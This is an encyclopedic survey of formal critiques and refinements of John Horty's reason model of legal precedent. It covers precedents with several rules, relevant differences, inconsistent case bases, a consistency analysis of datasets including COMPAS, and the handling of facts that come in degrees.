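# Formal critiques and refinements of John Horty's reason model of precedent

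## Horty's reason model of precedent

The reason model of precedent is a formal account of how past court decisions bind later courts. John Horty, a philosopher at the University of Maryland, set it out in *Rules and Reasons in the Theory of Precedent* (2011) and developed it in the book *The Logic of Precedent* (2025). Its central idea is that a court ranks the reasons for the winning side above those for the losing side when it decides a case, and that later courts may decide freely as long as they do not contradict that ranking. Most of the formal criticism comes from researchers in AI and law, a field that builds computational models of legal argument. Adam Rigoni, Henry Prakken and Wijnand van Woerkom have each proposed replacements for parts of the model.

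The model addresses an old puzzle about what exactly binds a later court in the common law, the legal tradition, found in England, the United States and other countries, in which court decisions form part of the law. Under the doctrine of *stare decisis* ("standing by things decided"), a later court must follow a binding decision even if it thinks the decision wrong, unless it has the power to overrule it. Yet any court, including one too low in the hierarchy to overrule anything, may *distinguish* a precedent, which means declining to follow it because the new facts differ in a way that matters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning* therefore describes the duty as one to either follow or distinguish. Since no two disputes have identical facts, the freedom to distinguish could leave the duty to follow with no force.

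Lawyers usually say that the binding part of a decision is its *ratio decidendi*, the proposition of law for which the case is authority. Other views that the judges express are *obiter dicta* and bind nobody. Reading the ratio as a rule, much like a clause in a statute, is natural but hard to reconcile with the practice of distinguishing. Suppose a court holds a company liable for misusing a trade secret because it got the secret by deceiving the owner. The rule would be that whoever obtains a secret by deception is liable. That rule ought to settle every case in which someone obtains a secret by deception, yet a court that distinguishes the precedent does so in such a case.

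Defenders of the rule view reply that the later court amends the rule, but that the new ruling must keep the conditions of the old one and still support the result of the earlier case. This is coherent, but it is hard to see why a lower court should have this limited power to rewrite a higher court's rules. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry points out, England's Court of Appeal could not overrule the House of Lords, for a long time the country's highest court, but it could distinguish the Lords' decisions.

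Grant Lamond argued in *Do precedents create rules?* (2005) that precedents do not create rules. On Lamond's view, a precedent is a decision on the balance of reasons in one case, and later courts must treat that decision as correct. The ratio states the facts that the court thought decisive, and the decision implies that nothing on the other side of the case was enough to defeat them. A later court may therefore rely on a new fact that the first court never had to weigh, but not on one that the first court weighed and found insufficient, because that would amount to treating the first decision as wrong.

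### Materials from AI and law

Horty turned this idea into a logic by drawing on two computer programs. HYPO, which Edwina Rissland and Kevin Ashley introduced in 1987, and its successor CATO, by Vincent Aleven and Ashley, generate the arguments that good lawyers might exchange about American trade-secrets law. CATO represents a case as a set of factors together with an outcome. One side cites a precedent that has the outcome it wants and shares at least one factor in its favour with the current dispute. The other side can cite a precedent that went the opposite way, or it can distinguish the first one by pointing to a factor in its own favour that the precedent lacked, or to a factor that helped the precedent's winner but is missing from the current dispute. Neither program decides which side should win, and Prakken (2021), in *A formal analysis of some factor- and precedent-based accounts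 of precedential constraint*, notes that the early work on them left open which decisions a body of precedents compels or permits, the question Horty took up.

Horty and Bench-Capon (2012), in *A factor-based definition of precedential constraint*, connected the reason model to this research. Lamond offered reasons in place of rules, whereas they treat a reason as the premise of a rule. The rule holds only other things being equal, and the ranking of reasons determines which of two conflicting rules prevails.

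They also objected, on more technical grounds, to Lamond's description of legal doctrine as a growing list of single facts that have failed to defeat a given ratio. Suppose one court has held that deception outweighs the owner's own disclosure of the secret, and another that deception outweighs the ease of copying the product. Both facts go on the list. A third court might still conclude that disclosure and easy copying *together* outweigh deception, but a list of single facts seems unable to leave that possibility open. The reason model therefore compares sets of facts.

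### The definitions

A *factor* is a legally relevant fact that is either present or absent and always favours the same side. This report uses a slightly trimmed version of Prakken's trade-secrets example throughout. The plaintiff owns a secret and accuses the defendant of misusing it. Two factors favour the plaintiff: the defendant obtained the secret by deceiving the plaintiff (*deceived*), and the plaintiff had taken security measures (*measures*). Three favour the defendant: the information is obtainable elsewhere (*obtainable*), the plaintiff had voluntarily disclosed it to outsiders (*disclosed*), and a competitor could reverse-engineer the product (*reverse-eng*).

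Someone must compile these lists of factors before the logic can be applied. Horty and Bench-Capon concede that judges rarely if ever refer to factors in this sense, and researchers on trade-secrets law supplemented the decisions with treatises such as the Restatement of Torts to find out what to look for.

A *fact situation* F is a set of factors. A *reason* is a set of factors that all favour the same side, and it holds in F when it is a subset of F. A *case* is a triple ⟨F, R, s⟩, where s is the side that won and R is the reason the court treated as sufficient for deciding for s. R must favour s and hold in F. The *rule* of the case is "if R, then s", which represents the ratio. A *case base* is a set of cases.

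In the precedent for the example, the plaintiff won on the ground of deception:

- F = {deceived, measures, obtainable, disclosed}
- R = {deceived}
- s = plaintiff

Security measures were among the facts, but the court did not rest its decision on them.

Next comes the *priority ordering*. Let L be the set of all factors in F that favour the loser. The case then places a reason U for the losing side below a reason V for the winning side, in symbols U < V, exactly when

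U ⊆ L and R ⊆ V.

The first condition is based on the idea that if R outweighed all the loser's factors together, it also outweighs any subset of them. The second is based on the idea that further factors for the winner do not make R weaker. Here L is {obtainable, disclosed}, so the precedent yields {obtainable, disclosed} < {deceived}, {disclosed} < {deceived}, and {disclosed} < {deceived, measures}. It yields nothing about {measures} alone, because the court never held that security measures would have been enough.

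The second idea can be doubted. In an earlier example from Prakken about jogging in hot and wet weather, the two facts together point a different way than one would expect from each alone. Horty and Bench-Capon answer that "hot and wet" then counts as a separate factor, alongside "hot" and "wet". This preserves the principle but makes more work for whoever draws up the list of factors.

A case base places U below V when at least one of its cases does. It is *inconsistent* when it places some U below some V and also V below U, and otherwise it is *consistent*. Now take a consistent case base and a new fact situation F. The court may decide F for side s on the reason R if the case base remains consistent after the addition of ⟨F, R, s⟩. A decision for s is *forced* when no reason for the other side that holds in F would pass this test. (Prakken later found a shortcut for checking this.)

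### The result model

Horty compares the reason model with a weaker alternative, the *result model*, which does not use R. Under the result model, a precedent binds only when the new case is at least as strong for the winning side in every respect. If W is the set of factors in the precedent that favoured the winner and L, as before, is the set that favoured the loser, the precedent forces the same outcome exactly when the new case contains all of W and no factor for the losing side outside L. Lawyers call this *a fortiori* reasoning, because a plaintiff who won the earlier case must certainly win one that is at least as strong.

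The legal theorist Arthur Goodhart argued for something close to this in 1930. He located the ratio in the "material facts" of a case and its outcome, and gave little weight to how the court stated its reasons. Mullins (2026) draws the connection in *Distinguishing and Reinterpreting in the Reason Model of Precedent*. A standing objection to Goodhart is that, without the court's reasoning, nothing determines which of many true descriptions of the facts is the material one. The objection is somewhat weaker against the formal version, because the analyst fixes the descriptions in advance, but arguably it then applies to the analyst's choice of descriptions.

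For a consistent case base, the reason model's test for a forced decision is almost the same as the result model's, with R in place of W. The new case must contain the factors that the earlier court cited, but it need not contain the other factors that favoured the winner. Since R is a subset of W, the reason model forces every decision that the result model forces. Horty proved that the two models agree when every court cites all the factors on the winning side. A court that writes a shorter rule thus binds later courts more tightly, and a court that is unsure whether deception alone would suffice can narrow its rule by citing security measures as well.

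### One precedent and two new cases

Two further disputes illustrate how the models differ. In Case A, the defendant again deceived the plaintiff and the plaintiff had again disclosed the secret, but there were no security measures. Case B is the same, except that the product can also be reverse-engineered.

| Factor | Favours | Precedent | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| deceived | plaintiff | yes | yes | yes |
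| measures | plaintiff | yes | no | no |
| obtainable | defendant | yes | no | no |
| disclosed | defendant | yes | yes | yes |
| reverse-eng | defendant | no | no | yes |

Suppose the court in Case A wants to find for the defendant. The only factor it can cite is disclosure, so its decision would place {deceived} below {disclosed}. But the precedent already places {disclosed} below {deceived}, so the decision would make the case base inconsistent. The reason model therefore requires the court to find for the plaintiff.

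Under the result model, the court in Case A may decide either way. The winner's factors in the precedent were {deceived, measures}, and Case A lacks one of them. The defendant's position is also weaker, since the information is no longer obtainable elsewhere, but this does not change the result. The model binds the court only if the new case is at least as strong for the plaintiff in *every* respect, so a gain in one respect cannot offset a loss in another.

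The better answer depends on how much weight one gives the earlier court's statement that deception was enough. A defendant's lawyer would surely point out that the earlier plaintiff had at least guarded the secret, and CATO allows that argument. Lamond also considers it common to distinguish a precedent by relying on one of its facts that was not part of its ratio. Mullins reports that Horty calls this "negative distinguishing" and regards it as overruling by implication, because it treats as necessary a fact the first court held unnecessary. The result in Case A would change if the analyst counted the absence of security measures as a separate factor for the defendant, which seems reasonable here. This does not work in general, because bribing the plaintiff's employee counts against a defendant, but the lack of a bribe hardly counts in the defendant's favour.

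In Case B both models leave the court free to decide for either side. Under the result model, the *a fortiori* argument fails because Case B lacks the security measures and has a new factor for the defendant. The new factor would defeat the argument even if the security measures were present. Under the reason model, the court can distinguish the precedent by finding for the defendant on the reason {reverse-eng}. That decision ranks {reverse-eng} above {deceived}, and the precedent contains no contrary ranking because nobody in that case could have reverse-engineered the product.

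To rule for the defendant, the court in Case B must cite a reason containing at least one factor that was absent from the precedent case. A ruling on {disclosed} alone would contradict the precedent, exactly as in Case A. The court could cite {reverse-eng} or, more cautiously, {disclosed, reverse-eng}. If it cites {reverse-eng} alone, a later plaintiff who shows only deception must lose whenever the product is open to reverse engineering. If it cites both factors, such a plaintiff may still win where there was no disclosure. The court may also find for the plaintiff on {deceived}, which extends the precedent by adding reverse engineering to the factors that deception outweighs.

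None of these rulings amends the earlier rule. Each keeps the ranking of deception over disclosure and adds another ranking. This is Horty's answer to the puzzle about lower courts. A court that distinguishes a higher court's decision ranks a pair of reasons that the higher court left unranked, without changing the earlier rule.

### The assumptions under attack

Critics have challenged three assumptions of the model, one of which concerns the case base. Horty and Bench-Capon assume that every case has a single, clear rule, and they list what this leaves out: judges who offer several rules for one decision, majorities whose members rely on different rules, and judgments with no general rule. Rigoni's 2015 changes to the model include allowing a case to have more than one rule. Even a lone judge's ratio can be hard to identify. The decision that held a manufacturer liable for a decomposing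 snail in a bottle of ginger beer could be read as covering beverages, consumables, or any article that can injure people if carelessly made. The definitions also assume that the case base is consistent, but the same paper by Horty and Bench-Capon cites evidence that theories able to explain every case in a substantial collection are rare.

The model also assumes that a factor is either present or absent. In the example, the plaintiff either disclosed the secret or did not, but a court would want to know how many people heard it and how strict the security measures were. HYPO could already record such differences of degree, using what its designers called dimensions.

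Finally, the model is what Mullins calls "flat", meaning that it goes from the factors to the outcome in one step. Courts often make intermediate findings. They may first ask whether the information was a trade secret, which depends on both security measures and disclosure, and only then whether the defendant obtained it improperly, where deception matters. The reason model weighs all these factors together.

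## Which rules a precedent carries and what happens when precedents conflict

Rigoni (2015), in *An improved factor based approach to precedential constraint*, argued that many decisions do not fit the assumption that each case has one rule. Some courts give several grounds for a decision and consider each sufficient. Some higher courts lay down a test that applies well beyond the dispute before them.

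### Several sufficient grounds

Rigoni's example of a decision with several grounds is *Newport Yacht Basin Association v. Supreme Northwest* (2012), from Washington State. The trial court awarded the winning defendant its attorney's fees on three grounds: a contract clause that gave fees to the prevailing party, a contractual promise of indemnity, and equitable principles of indemnity. It held that each ground would have been enough on its own. An appeals court later rejected all three, one by one.

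With only one rule available, the analyst has to merge the grounds into {fee-clause, indemnity-clause, equity} → defendant. A later defendant would then have to show all three, although the judge required only one. The appeals court's work also becomes hard to explain, because rejecting a single ground would have been enough to defeat the merged rule. Rigoni instead gives the case three rules:

- {fee-clause} → defendant
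- {indemnity-clause} → defendant
- {equity} → defendant

If P is the set of all the plaintiff's factors, the case now yields P < {fee-clause}, P < {indemnity-clause} and P < {equity}.

Letting a case carry several rules requires almost no change to the logic. A case base pools the rankings from its cases, so one case with three rules adds the same rankings as three ordinary cases with the same facts and winner, each with one of the rules. The tests for consistency and for forced decisions depend only on those rankings, so they don't need to change.

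Counting all three grounds as ratio conflicts with the dictionary definition Rigoni starts from, which says the ratio is a rule "without which the case must have been decided differently". None of the three meets that definition, since the other two would have supported the award without it. Counting all three still seems right, because it would be odd if a court bound the courts below it when it gave one good ground but not when it gave three.

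### Tests that reach beyond the case

The second problem is harder. In *Lemon v. Kurtzman* (1971), the US Supreme Court struck down Pennsylvania and Rhode Island statutes that gave religious schools public money under state supervision. The challengers relied on the Establishment Clause of the First Amendment, which forbids laws "respecting an establishment of religion". The Court announced that a statute must have a secular purpose, must have a primary effect that neither advances nor inhibits religion, and must not entangle government excessively with religion. It found that the statutes had a secular purpose, left their effect undecided, and ruled against them because the supervision created too much entanglement.

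Horty's model can extract only the rule {entanglement} → plaintiff from this decision. The purpose and effect tests become dicta, although lawyers and lower courts treated them as binding too. Merging all the tests into one rule would be worse, because a challenger would have to show that a statute failed every one of them.

Rigoni considers tracing the purpose and effect tests back to *School District v. Schempp* (1963), in which the challengers won and both reasons were present. That would leave the model intact. However, *Lemon* would then add nothing on purpose or effect, and it would be difficult to see why lawyers regarded it as a new three-part test. He prefers to drop the requirement that a rule's reason must hold in the facts of its own case. *Lemon* then carries two rules with hypothetical reasons and one with an actual reason:

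- {no-secular-purpose} → plaintiff
- {religious-effect} → plaintiff
- {entanglement} → plaintiff

How much the hypothetical reasons weigh is unclear, because the Court never had to weigh them against opposing reasons. If they outrank only the empty set, a later court could uphold a statute with no secular purpose as soon as it found one factor in the statute's favour. Making the rules exceptionless would be too strict. In *Lee v. Weisman* (1992), a case about school prayer, the Supreme Court applied a test based on coercion without overruling *Lemon*.

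Rigoni gives the hypothetical reasons the same weight as the reason that decided the case. Let D be the set of all factors that favoured the statutes. Entanglement outweighed D, and the Court treated failure on any of the tests as sufficient. Rigoni infers that the other two reasons would also have outweighed D, which gives D < {no-secular-purpose} and D < {religious-effect} alongside D < {entanglement}. Later decisions can still give the three reasons different weights.

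This is a reasonable reading of *Lemon*, but it adds a guess about what the Court would have done to an ordering meant to record what courts have done. Rigoni concedes a related problem. A rule whose reason was absent from the case looks like plain dicta. One of his main arguments for rule-based models is that they capture the line between ratio and dicta, and that argument weakens as the model blurs the line.

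A defender of the original model could answer that landmark decisions fall outside it, since Horty and Bench-Capon meant it for stable periods in the law. We don't think this helps much. A lower court in 1980 still had to apply *Lemon*, and the analyst has to put something in the case base to represent it. The Supreme Court has since abandoned the test, as it confirmed in *Kennedy v. Bremerton School District* (2022), but multi-part tests exist in many other areas of law. (What counts as a secular purpose is a further question, for which Rigoni adds a second level of reasons.)

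### Cases that arrive already interpreted

Both repairs assume that the rules a court laid down are already known. Mullins objects that the facts and the ratio come from outside the model, whereas real courts argue about them and sometimes revise them. His main concern is *restrictive reinterpretation*, in which a later court replaces a precedent's reason R with a larger reason that also held in the facts of that precedent. The House of Lords did this with the doctrine of common employment, which protected employers from liability when one employee injured another. The Lords read the earlier cases as covering only employees engaged in the same activity.

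In the trade-secrets precedent, a court could reread {deceived} as {deceived, measures} and then find for the defendant in Case A. Mullins shows that the reason model collapses into the result model if courts may do this without limit. They could enlarge every rule until it cited all the factors that favored the winner, and the two models agree when every rule does so. Later courts would then not be bound by the reasons the earlier court stated.

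In defence, Mullins classes the practice as a constrained form of overruling, which needs a different justification from distinguishing, and looks for further limits on its use. He also mentions Rigoni's later proposal, which gives each case a set of reasonable interpretations. A precedent that the court has no power to distinguish then binds it when all these interpretations lead to the same result. This would accommodate ambiguous opinions, but someone still has to supply the interpretations and decide which are reasonable.

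### Relevant differences

Once the facts and rules are fixed, Prakken offers a much simpler way to find out what they require. Take a precedent that side s won, with the reason R and the set L of the loser's factors. Let F be a new fact situation, and let F⁻ be the factors in F that favour the other side. The *relevant differences* between the precedent and the new case are

(R \ F) ∪ (F⁻ \ L),

where X \ Y means the members of X that are not in Y. These are the factors that the earlier court relied on and that are now missing, together with any factors for the losing side that are new.

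Prakken proves that a consistent case base forces a decision for s exactly when some precedent for s has no relevant difference from the new case. If a precedent for s has no relevant difference, any reason the court could cite for the other side lies within L, and the precedent already ranks that reason below R, which also holds in F. A decision based on that reason would reverse the ranking. If every precedent for s has a relevant difference, the court can decide for the other side by citing all of F⁻. This decision could conflict only with a precedent that ranked F⁻ below some reason for s in the new case, and such a precedent would have no relevant difference.

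In Case A the set of relevant differences is empty, and in Case B it is {reverse-eng}. For the result model, R is replaced with all the winner's factors, and the sets become {measures} and {measures, reverse-eng}. Under Horty's definition, the court has to try every reason available to the other side, and ten factors yield 1,023 of them, whereas Prakken's test needs one comparison per precedent.

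Prakken also proves that when two precedents with opposite outcomes both differ from a new case, so that neither settles it, neither set of differences contains the other. Suppose the defendant won a second precedent, despite having bribed the plaintiff's employee, because the information was obtainable elsewhere and the plaintiff had disclosed it. A new dispute involves bribery, security measures, disclosure and a product open to reverse engineering. It differs from the plaintiff's precedent by {deceived, reverse-eng} and from the defendant's by {measures, obtainable}. Neither lawyer can therefore argue that the opponent's precedent has all the differences of their own precedent plus others.

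### Absent factors

The analyst could treat every unlisted factor, such as the missing security measures in Case A, as false (a closed-world assumption) and count its negation in favour of the other side. Prakken found that this policy never changes what the result model forces but can change what the reason model forces.

His counterexample needs only two factors, p₁ and p₂, which both favour the plaintiff. The precedent contains both, and the court finds for the plaintiff on the basis of {p₁}. The new case contains only p₁. There is no relevant difference, so the reason model requires a decision for the plaintiff. But if the absence of p₂ counts as a factor for the defendant, the new case contains ¬p₂ ("not p₂") and the precedent does not, so the court may distinguish the precedent. Under the result model, the court is free to decide for either side whether or not ¬p₂ is included.

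Case A has this structure, with deception as p₁ and security measures as p₂. In the reason model, negated factors can free a court from a precedent but never constrain it further. Prakken's definitions also imply that if the analyst adds the negation of every factor, the reason model forces only the decisions that the result model forces. Mullins describes the same collapse, but here the analyst causes it when listing the factors.

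Horty suggests deciding for each factor whether to add its negation as a factor too. Rissland and Ashley would add a negated factor only if judges in some case had said that the factor's absence counted. This stricter policy seems safer to us, given how much depends on the choice. Missing information is also a problem, because when a list omits *disclosed*, it may be that the plaintiff told nobody or that nobody knows whether the plaintiff told anyone.

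### When the precedents already conflict

Prakken's test for the reason model and Horty's original definition both assume a consistent case base. If the case base already contains a contradiction, adding another case cannot remove it, so no reason for either side can pass the consistency test. Horty's definition then requires deciding every dispute for both the plaintiff and the defendant, even disputes unrelated to the contradiction.

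Canavotto (2022), in *Precedential Constraint Derived from Inconsistent Case Bases*, develops a repair that Horty had suggested in 2011 but not worked out. Courts need not keep the case base consistent, but they must not introduce any *new* inconsistency. Let inc(Γ) be the set of pairs of reasons that the case base Γ ranks both ways. A court may then add a case c if

inc(Γ ∪ {c}) ⊆ inc(Γ).

Her example concerns people who moved abroad and want to change their fiscal domicile, the country that taxes their income. Mr. A spent only a month abroad but had a permanent job there, and his home country won because of the short stay. Mrs. B had a short stay, a permanent job and a foreign bank account, and she won because of the job. The two decisions rank {short-stay} and {job} in opposite orders.

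Mr. C has a short stay abroad, a job there and a house at home. A decision in his favour would have to rank {short-stay, house} below {job}. Mr. A's case implies the reverse, because adding the house only strengthens the home country's reason. Mrs. B's case does not help Mr. C, since she owned no house. A decision for him would therefore create a new contradiction, so the home country must win. If he had no house, the court could decide either way, because each decision would only repeat a ranking already found in one of the precedents.

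Canavotto turns this reasoning into a general test. A precedent *defeats* a proposed decision if the precedent went the other way, its reason holds in the new case, and the reason now proposed held in the precedent. A precedent *supports* a proposed decision if it went the same way for a reason that the proposed reason includes, and the opposing side in the precedent had every factor that it has in the new case. The court may make any decision except one that has a defeater and no supporter.

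Canavotto proves that at least one decision is always permitted and that the precedents never require both outcomes. For consistent case bases, the new definition agrees with Horty's. Checking all pairs of opposed reasons takes 2^(m+n) comparisons for m factors on one side and n on the other, which is over a million with ten factors on each side, but her method needs at most p + 2q, where p is the number of precedents against the proposed decision and q is the number in its favour.

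Where the precedents permit both outcomes, she suggests preferring a decision with fewer defeaters and at least as many supporters. This is less convincing, because it counts near-identical rulings separately and gives a trial court the same weight as a supreme court. She also leaves open how to choose when some decisions for each side beat some decisions for the other.

### Consistency in data

How much this repair matters in practice depends on how often case bases are inconsistent. Some indirect evidence comes from *A Fortiori Case-Based Reasoning* (van Woerkom, Grossi and colleagues, 2024), which treats data sets as case bases in order to explain the decisions of opaque machine-learning systems. Each row of a system's training data has features and an outcome, much like the facts and result of a case, so one can explain a decision by citing training examples as precedents. The Dutch police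 already use a related model in a system that helps staff classify web shops.

A row of data has no stated reason, so the researchers used the result model, extended to features that take a range of values. They called a row inconsistent if another row forces the opposite outcome for it, and they measured the percentage of consistent rows. They also had to specify which values of each feature favour which outcome, which they estimated from the data in two ways, by simple correlation and by logistic regression, which considers all the features together.

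| Data set | Rows | Consistent (correlation) | Consistent (regression) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mushrooms | 8,124 | 98.8% | 100% |
| Tort | 1,024 | 98.6% | 98.6% |
| University admission | 500 | 80.2% | 91.2% |
| Telephone customers | 7,010 | 59.2% | 95.6% |
| Welfare | 99,988 | 71.1% | 48.5% |
| Reoffending (COMPAS) | 5,873 | 8.1% | 8.1% |

Most of these sets are largely artificial, but the COMPAS set is real. It records whether people arrested in Broward County, Florida, reoffended within two years. The news organisation ProPublica published it while investigating COMPAS, a commercial program that predicts reoffending.

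A few unusual people account for most of the inconsistency behind the 8.1% figure, so it does not mean that nine rows in ten are wrong. One is a 23-year-old man with eleven prior offences who did not reoffend. By *a fortiori* reasoning, nobody with a weaker record should reoffend either, but 1,765 such people did. Another is a 49-year-old woman with no prior offences who did reoffend, and her outcome conflicts with those of 2,296 people who did not. Together these two rows account for about three quarters of the 5,400 inconsistent ones. In a simplified version of the data, consistency rose from 4.2% to 100% when the researchers replaced the real outcomes with the predictions of a short rule based on age and prior offences.

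High consistency figures also need careful interpretation. Regression raised the consistency of the telephone data from 59.2% to 95.6%, but it also raised the number of *landmarks*, rows whose outcome no other row forces, from 1,259 to 6,009 out of 7,010. Most of that data set is consistent because its rows hardly constrain one another. The mushroom data fits the model better, since 23 landmarks force the outcomes of all the other rows.

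None of this measures the consistency of case law. The COMPAS outcomes record whether people reoffended, which is not a decision bound by precedent. Van Woerkom, Grossi and colleagues (2024) come somewhat closer in a companion study, *A Case-Based-Reasoning Analysis of the COMPAS Dataset*, which tests the program's own risk scores. They found that between 0% and 14% of the scores were consistent, given the personal details that ProPublica had collected. They attribute the inconsistency mainly to missing features, because the program also uses information such as drug problems and education. A defendant whose score looks too low may have had an advantage that the data does not record.

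The program's recommended level of supervision depends mainly on its risk scores, which the data contains. Consistency for these recommendations reached 100% when the researchers used the ten-point scores and ordered them by hand, but fell to 22% when they derived the ordering from a regression. The same analysis exposed an error in ProPublica's widely used data, where raw scores were converted to the ten-point scale inconsistently.

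## Facts that come in degrees

The ages and risk scores in the COMPAS data are matters of degree, and so are many of the facts that courts weigh. An analyst could divide the length of a stay abroad into factors such as "more than 12 months abroad" and "more than 24 months abroad". But the analyst would have to choose the cut-off points before any court has said which ones matter, and permanently fix which side each factor favours, even though courts may disagree about whether a stay of 18 months is long.

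The usual test case is again whether someone who moved abroad has changed fiscal domicile. Prakken and Giovanni Sartor introduced it in 1998. Only two facts count in the version used here: the number of months abroad and the percentage of income earned there during the stay. A higher value for either makes a change of domicile more plausible.

- Precedent: 30 months and 60%. The court found a change and ruled that 12 months suffice.
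- New case: 24 months and 75%.

One would expect the precedent to settle the new case, because the stay was twice the stated minimum and the income share is higher than before.

### Magnitude factors and the collapse

Horty extended both of his models to such facts in *Reasoning with Dimensions and Magnitudes*, a 2017 conference paper that he expanded in 2019. A *dimension* is a set of values ordered by how strongly they favor one side, with the reverse order for the other side. A fact situation assigns a value to every dimension. The result model is easy to extend because its *a fortiori* test can be applied to each dimension. Here 24 months is weaker than 30, so the result model leaves the court free to decide either way, even though the income share is higher.

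For the reason model, Horty needed something that a court could cite as a reason. A *magnitude factor* is the statement that a case's value on dimension d favours side s at least as much as a reference value p, which the court chooses. If p is 12 months, the factor means "at least 12 months" for the side arguing for a change and "at most 12 months" for the other side. A reason is a set of magnitude factors that favour the same side.

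Set inclusion no longer measures the strength of reasons, because {months ≥ 24} is stronger than {months ≥ 12} without containing it. Horty uses entailment instead. A reason V *entails* a reason R when every fact situation that satisfies V also satisfies R. A precedent with facts F and reason R then places a reason U for the losing side below a reason V for the winning side exactly when

F satisfies U, and V entails R.

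This looks like a faithful translation of the definition for factors. But suppose the court in the new case wants to find no change of domicile.

1. It cites {months ≤ 24}, which is true of the new taxpayer.
2. Its decision places {months ≥ 12} below {months ≤ 24}, since the new taxpayer was also away for at least 12 months.
3. The precedent contains the opposite ranking only if {months ≤ 24} was true of the earlier taxpayer.
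4. The earlier taxpayer was away for 30 months, so the precedent contains no such ranking and the case base stays consistent.

The court is therefore free, as it is under the result model. Any cut-off from 24 to 29 months would have worked. The precedent rules out only cut-offs of 30 months or more, because those would also have covered the earlier taxpayer.

More generally, a court can cite the new case's actual value on every dimension as a combined reason against the side that won the precedents. This combined reason was true of a precedent only if the new case is at least as strong for the precedent's winner on every dimension, and then the result model already forces the outcome. So the reason model forces only the outcomes that the result model forces, and the court's statement that 12 months suffice does not affect which outcomes are open to later courts.

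Broughton (2025), in *Weakening the Plaintiff's Case Without Strengthening the Defendant's*, traces the collapse to a difference between factors and dimensions. With factors, a plaintiff's case can get weaker without giving the defendant anything new to cite, as in Case A of the trade-secrets example. On a dimension, any change that weakens one side's case strengthens the other's, so a stay of 24 months instead of 30 gives the opposing lawyer a new argument. Broughton also shows how to make the models collapse with ordinary factors, which is less surprising given Prakken's results on negated factors.

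### Limiting the rules that courts may use

Horty's 2019 paper offers two repairs, both of which leave the ordering alone and restrict the court's choice of rule.

Under the first, the new rule must be *separated* from every existing rule that applies to the new case and supports the opposite outcome, so the two rules may not use the same dimension. The precedent's rule applies to the new taxpayer and uses months, so the court may cite only income. But any cap on income that covers the new taxpayer's 75% also covers the earlier taxpayer's 60%, and under the precedent such a reason ranks below {months ≥ 12}. The court therefore has no rule available for the other side and must find a change.

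The second repair requires the new rule to come from a class of *acceptable* rules. Horty leaves this class open and explores one version in which reference values must be salient points on the scale. The results depend heavily on which points count as salient. If only whole years count, the court can still rule that two years or less is too short, and the precedent does not help the new taxpayer. If the stay had lasted 25 months, the court would have needed a cut-off between 25 and 29 months. No whole year falls in that range, so the precedent would have forced a change. It is hard to see why a precedent's binding force should depend on where whole years fall, although a court might have better grounds for calling some thresholds arbitrary.

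Horty also tested the repairs by translating factor-based cases into dimensions. Each side has one dimension, whose values are sets of that side's factors. On the plaintiff's dimension, the precedent had {deceived, measures} and Case A has only {deceived}. After translation, the unrepaired model lets the court find for the defendant on the ground that the plaintiff's factors are no stronger than {deceived}, although the original reason model required a decision for the plaintiff. Horty proves that each repair fully restores the original pattern of constraint. Under the first repair, the defendant's rule fails because it uses the same dimension as the precedent's rule. For the second, he accepts only rules that translate some rule stated in factors, and no such rule lets the plaintiff's own factors support the defendant.

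### Switching points

Rigoni (2018), in *Representing dimensions within the reason model of precedent*, set out to undo the collapse in a different way. Bench-Capon and Atkinson (2017), in *Dimensions and Values for Reasoning with Legal Cases*, illustrate the disagreement between Rigoni and Horty with an example similar to the tax one. In the precedent, the stay abroad lasted 36 months and the court stated a minimum of one year. A later court rejects a stay of 18 months because it was shorter than two years. Horty wanted to allow the later decision, but Rigoni found it counterintuitive, given the reason stated in the precedent. As Bench-Capon and Atkinson put it, Rigoni treats the stated reason as ratio and Horty treats it as obiter.

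Horty's view has some merit. A court with a 36-month stay before it need not settle whether 12 months would be enough, and lawyers often discount remarks on questions a court did not have to decide. But if thresholds are dicta whenever the facts exceed them, most of the difference between the reason model and the result model disappears for dimensions.

On Rigoni's account, each dimension has a *switching point*, the value or range of values where it stops favouring one side and starts favouring the other. Values on either side of it behave like factors, with a fixed direction and a varying strength. If 12 months suffice for a change of domicile, the switching point for months cannot lie above 12. A stay of 24 months then favours a change, so a court cannot cite it against one. If an income share of 75% counted against a change, the 60% in the precedent would have counted against it even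 more strongly, yet it did not prevent one. The precedent therefore forces a change wherever the switching point for income lies.

Dimensions also rank reasons for the *same* side, which the factor model did not do. Being away for 24 months is a better reason for a change than being away for 12, whatever any court has said. Rigoni thinks dimensions matter to the reason model mainly because this ranking lets precedents bind in cases they could not reach with factors alone. For instance, if a court decides that 12 months away outweigh keeping a house at home, its decision also covers someone who kept a house and stayed away for 24 months.

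Bench-Capon and Atkinson object that both Horty and Rigoni turn dimensions into factors and so cannot trade one off against another, even though a larger share of foreign income may make up for a shorter absence. They propose plotting cases on a plane, with length of absence on one axis and share of foreign income on the other, and drawing a line between the region where domicile changes and the region where it does not. In their illustration, nobody changes domicile with less than 12 months abroad or less than a quarter of their income earned there. Within these limits, a longer absence makes up for a lower foreign share, at a rate that varies along the line. They add that the switching point for absence might depend on other facts, such as whether the taxpayer is a UK citizen.

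Prakken replies that a model of precedential constraint determines only which decisions the precedents require, and that courts balance one dimension against another in cases the precedents leave open. This reply works well for the first court that strikes a balance. Later courts can even reconstruct part of the line from that court's decisions, because each finding of a change settles every case with at least as many months and at least as high a share, and many such findings together trace the line in steps. The reply is weaker when a court bases its decision on the exchange rate itself, for example by holding that ten further percentage points of income make up for three months. That holding would also be a precedent, but a list of separate thresholds cannot express it.

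### Horty's revised ordering

Horty's *Modifying the reason model* (2020) drops the idea of restricting the court's choice of rule and instead strengthens the ordering that each precedent creates. Horty reasons that a court that relies on "at least 12 months" as a reason for a change must think it a better reason than "at most 12 months" is for the other side.

Thölke (2024), in *Towards a generalized Reason Model*, restates the definition. Let R̄ be the reason obtained by turning round every magnitude factor in R, so that it favours the other side at the same reference value. A precedent with facts F and reason R places U below V exactly when V entails R and either

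- F satisfies U, or
- R̄ entails U.

The second alternative is new. In the tax example, R is {months ≥ 12}, so R̄ is {months ≤ 12}. Anyone who was away for at most 12 months was also away for at most 24, so R̄ entails {months ≤ 24}. The precedent now ranks {months ≤ 24} below {months ≥ 12}, and a court that relied on the shorter stay alone would contradict it. The court cannot rely on income alone either, because a cap of 75% or more was true of the earlier taxpayer and the first alternative already ranks it below the precedent's reason.

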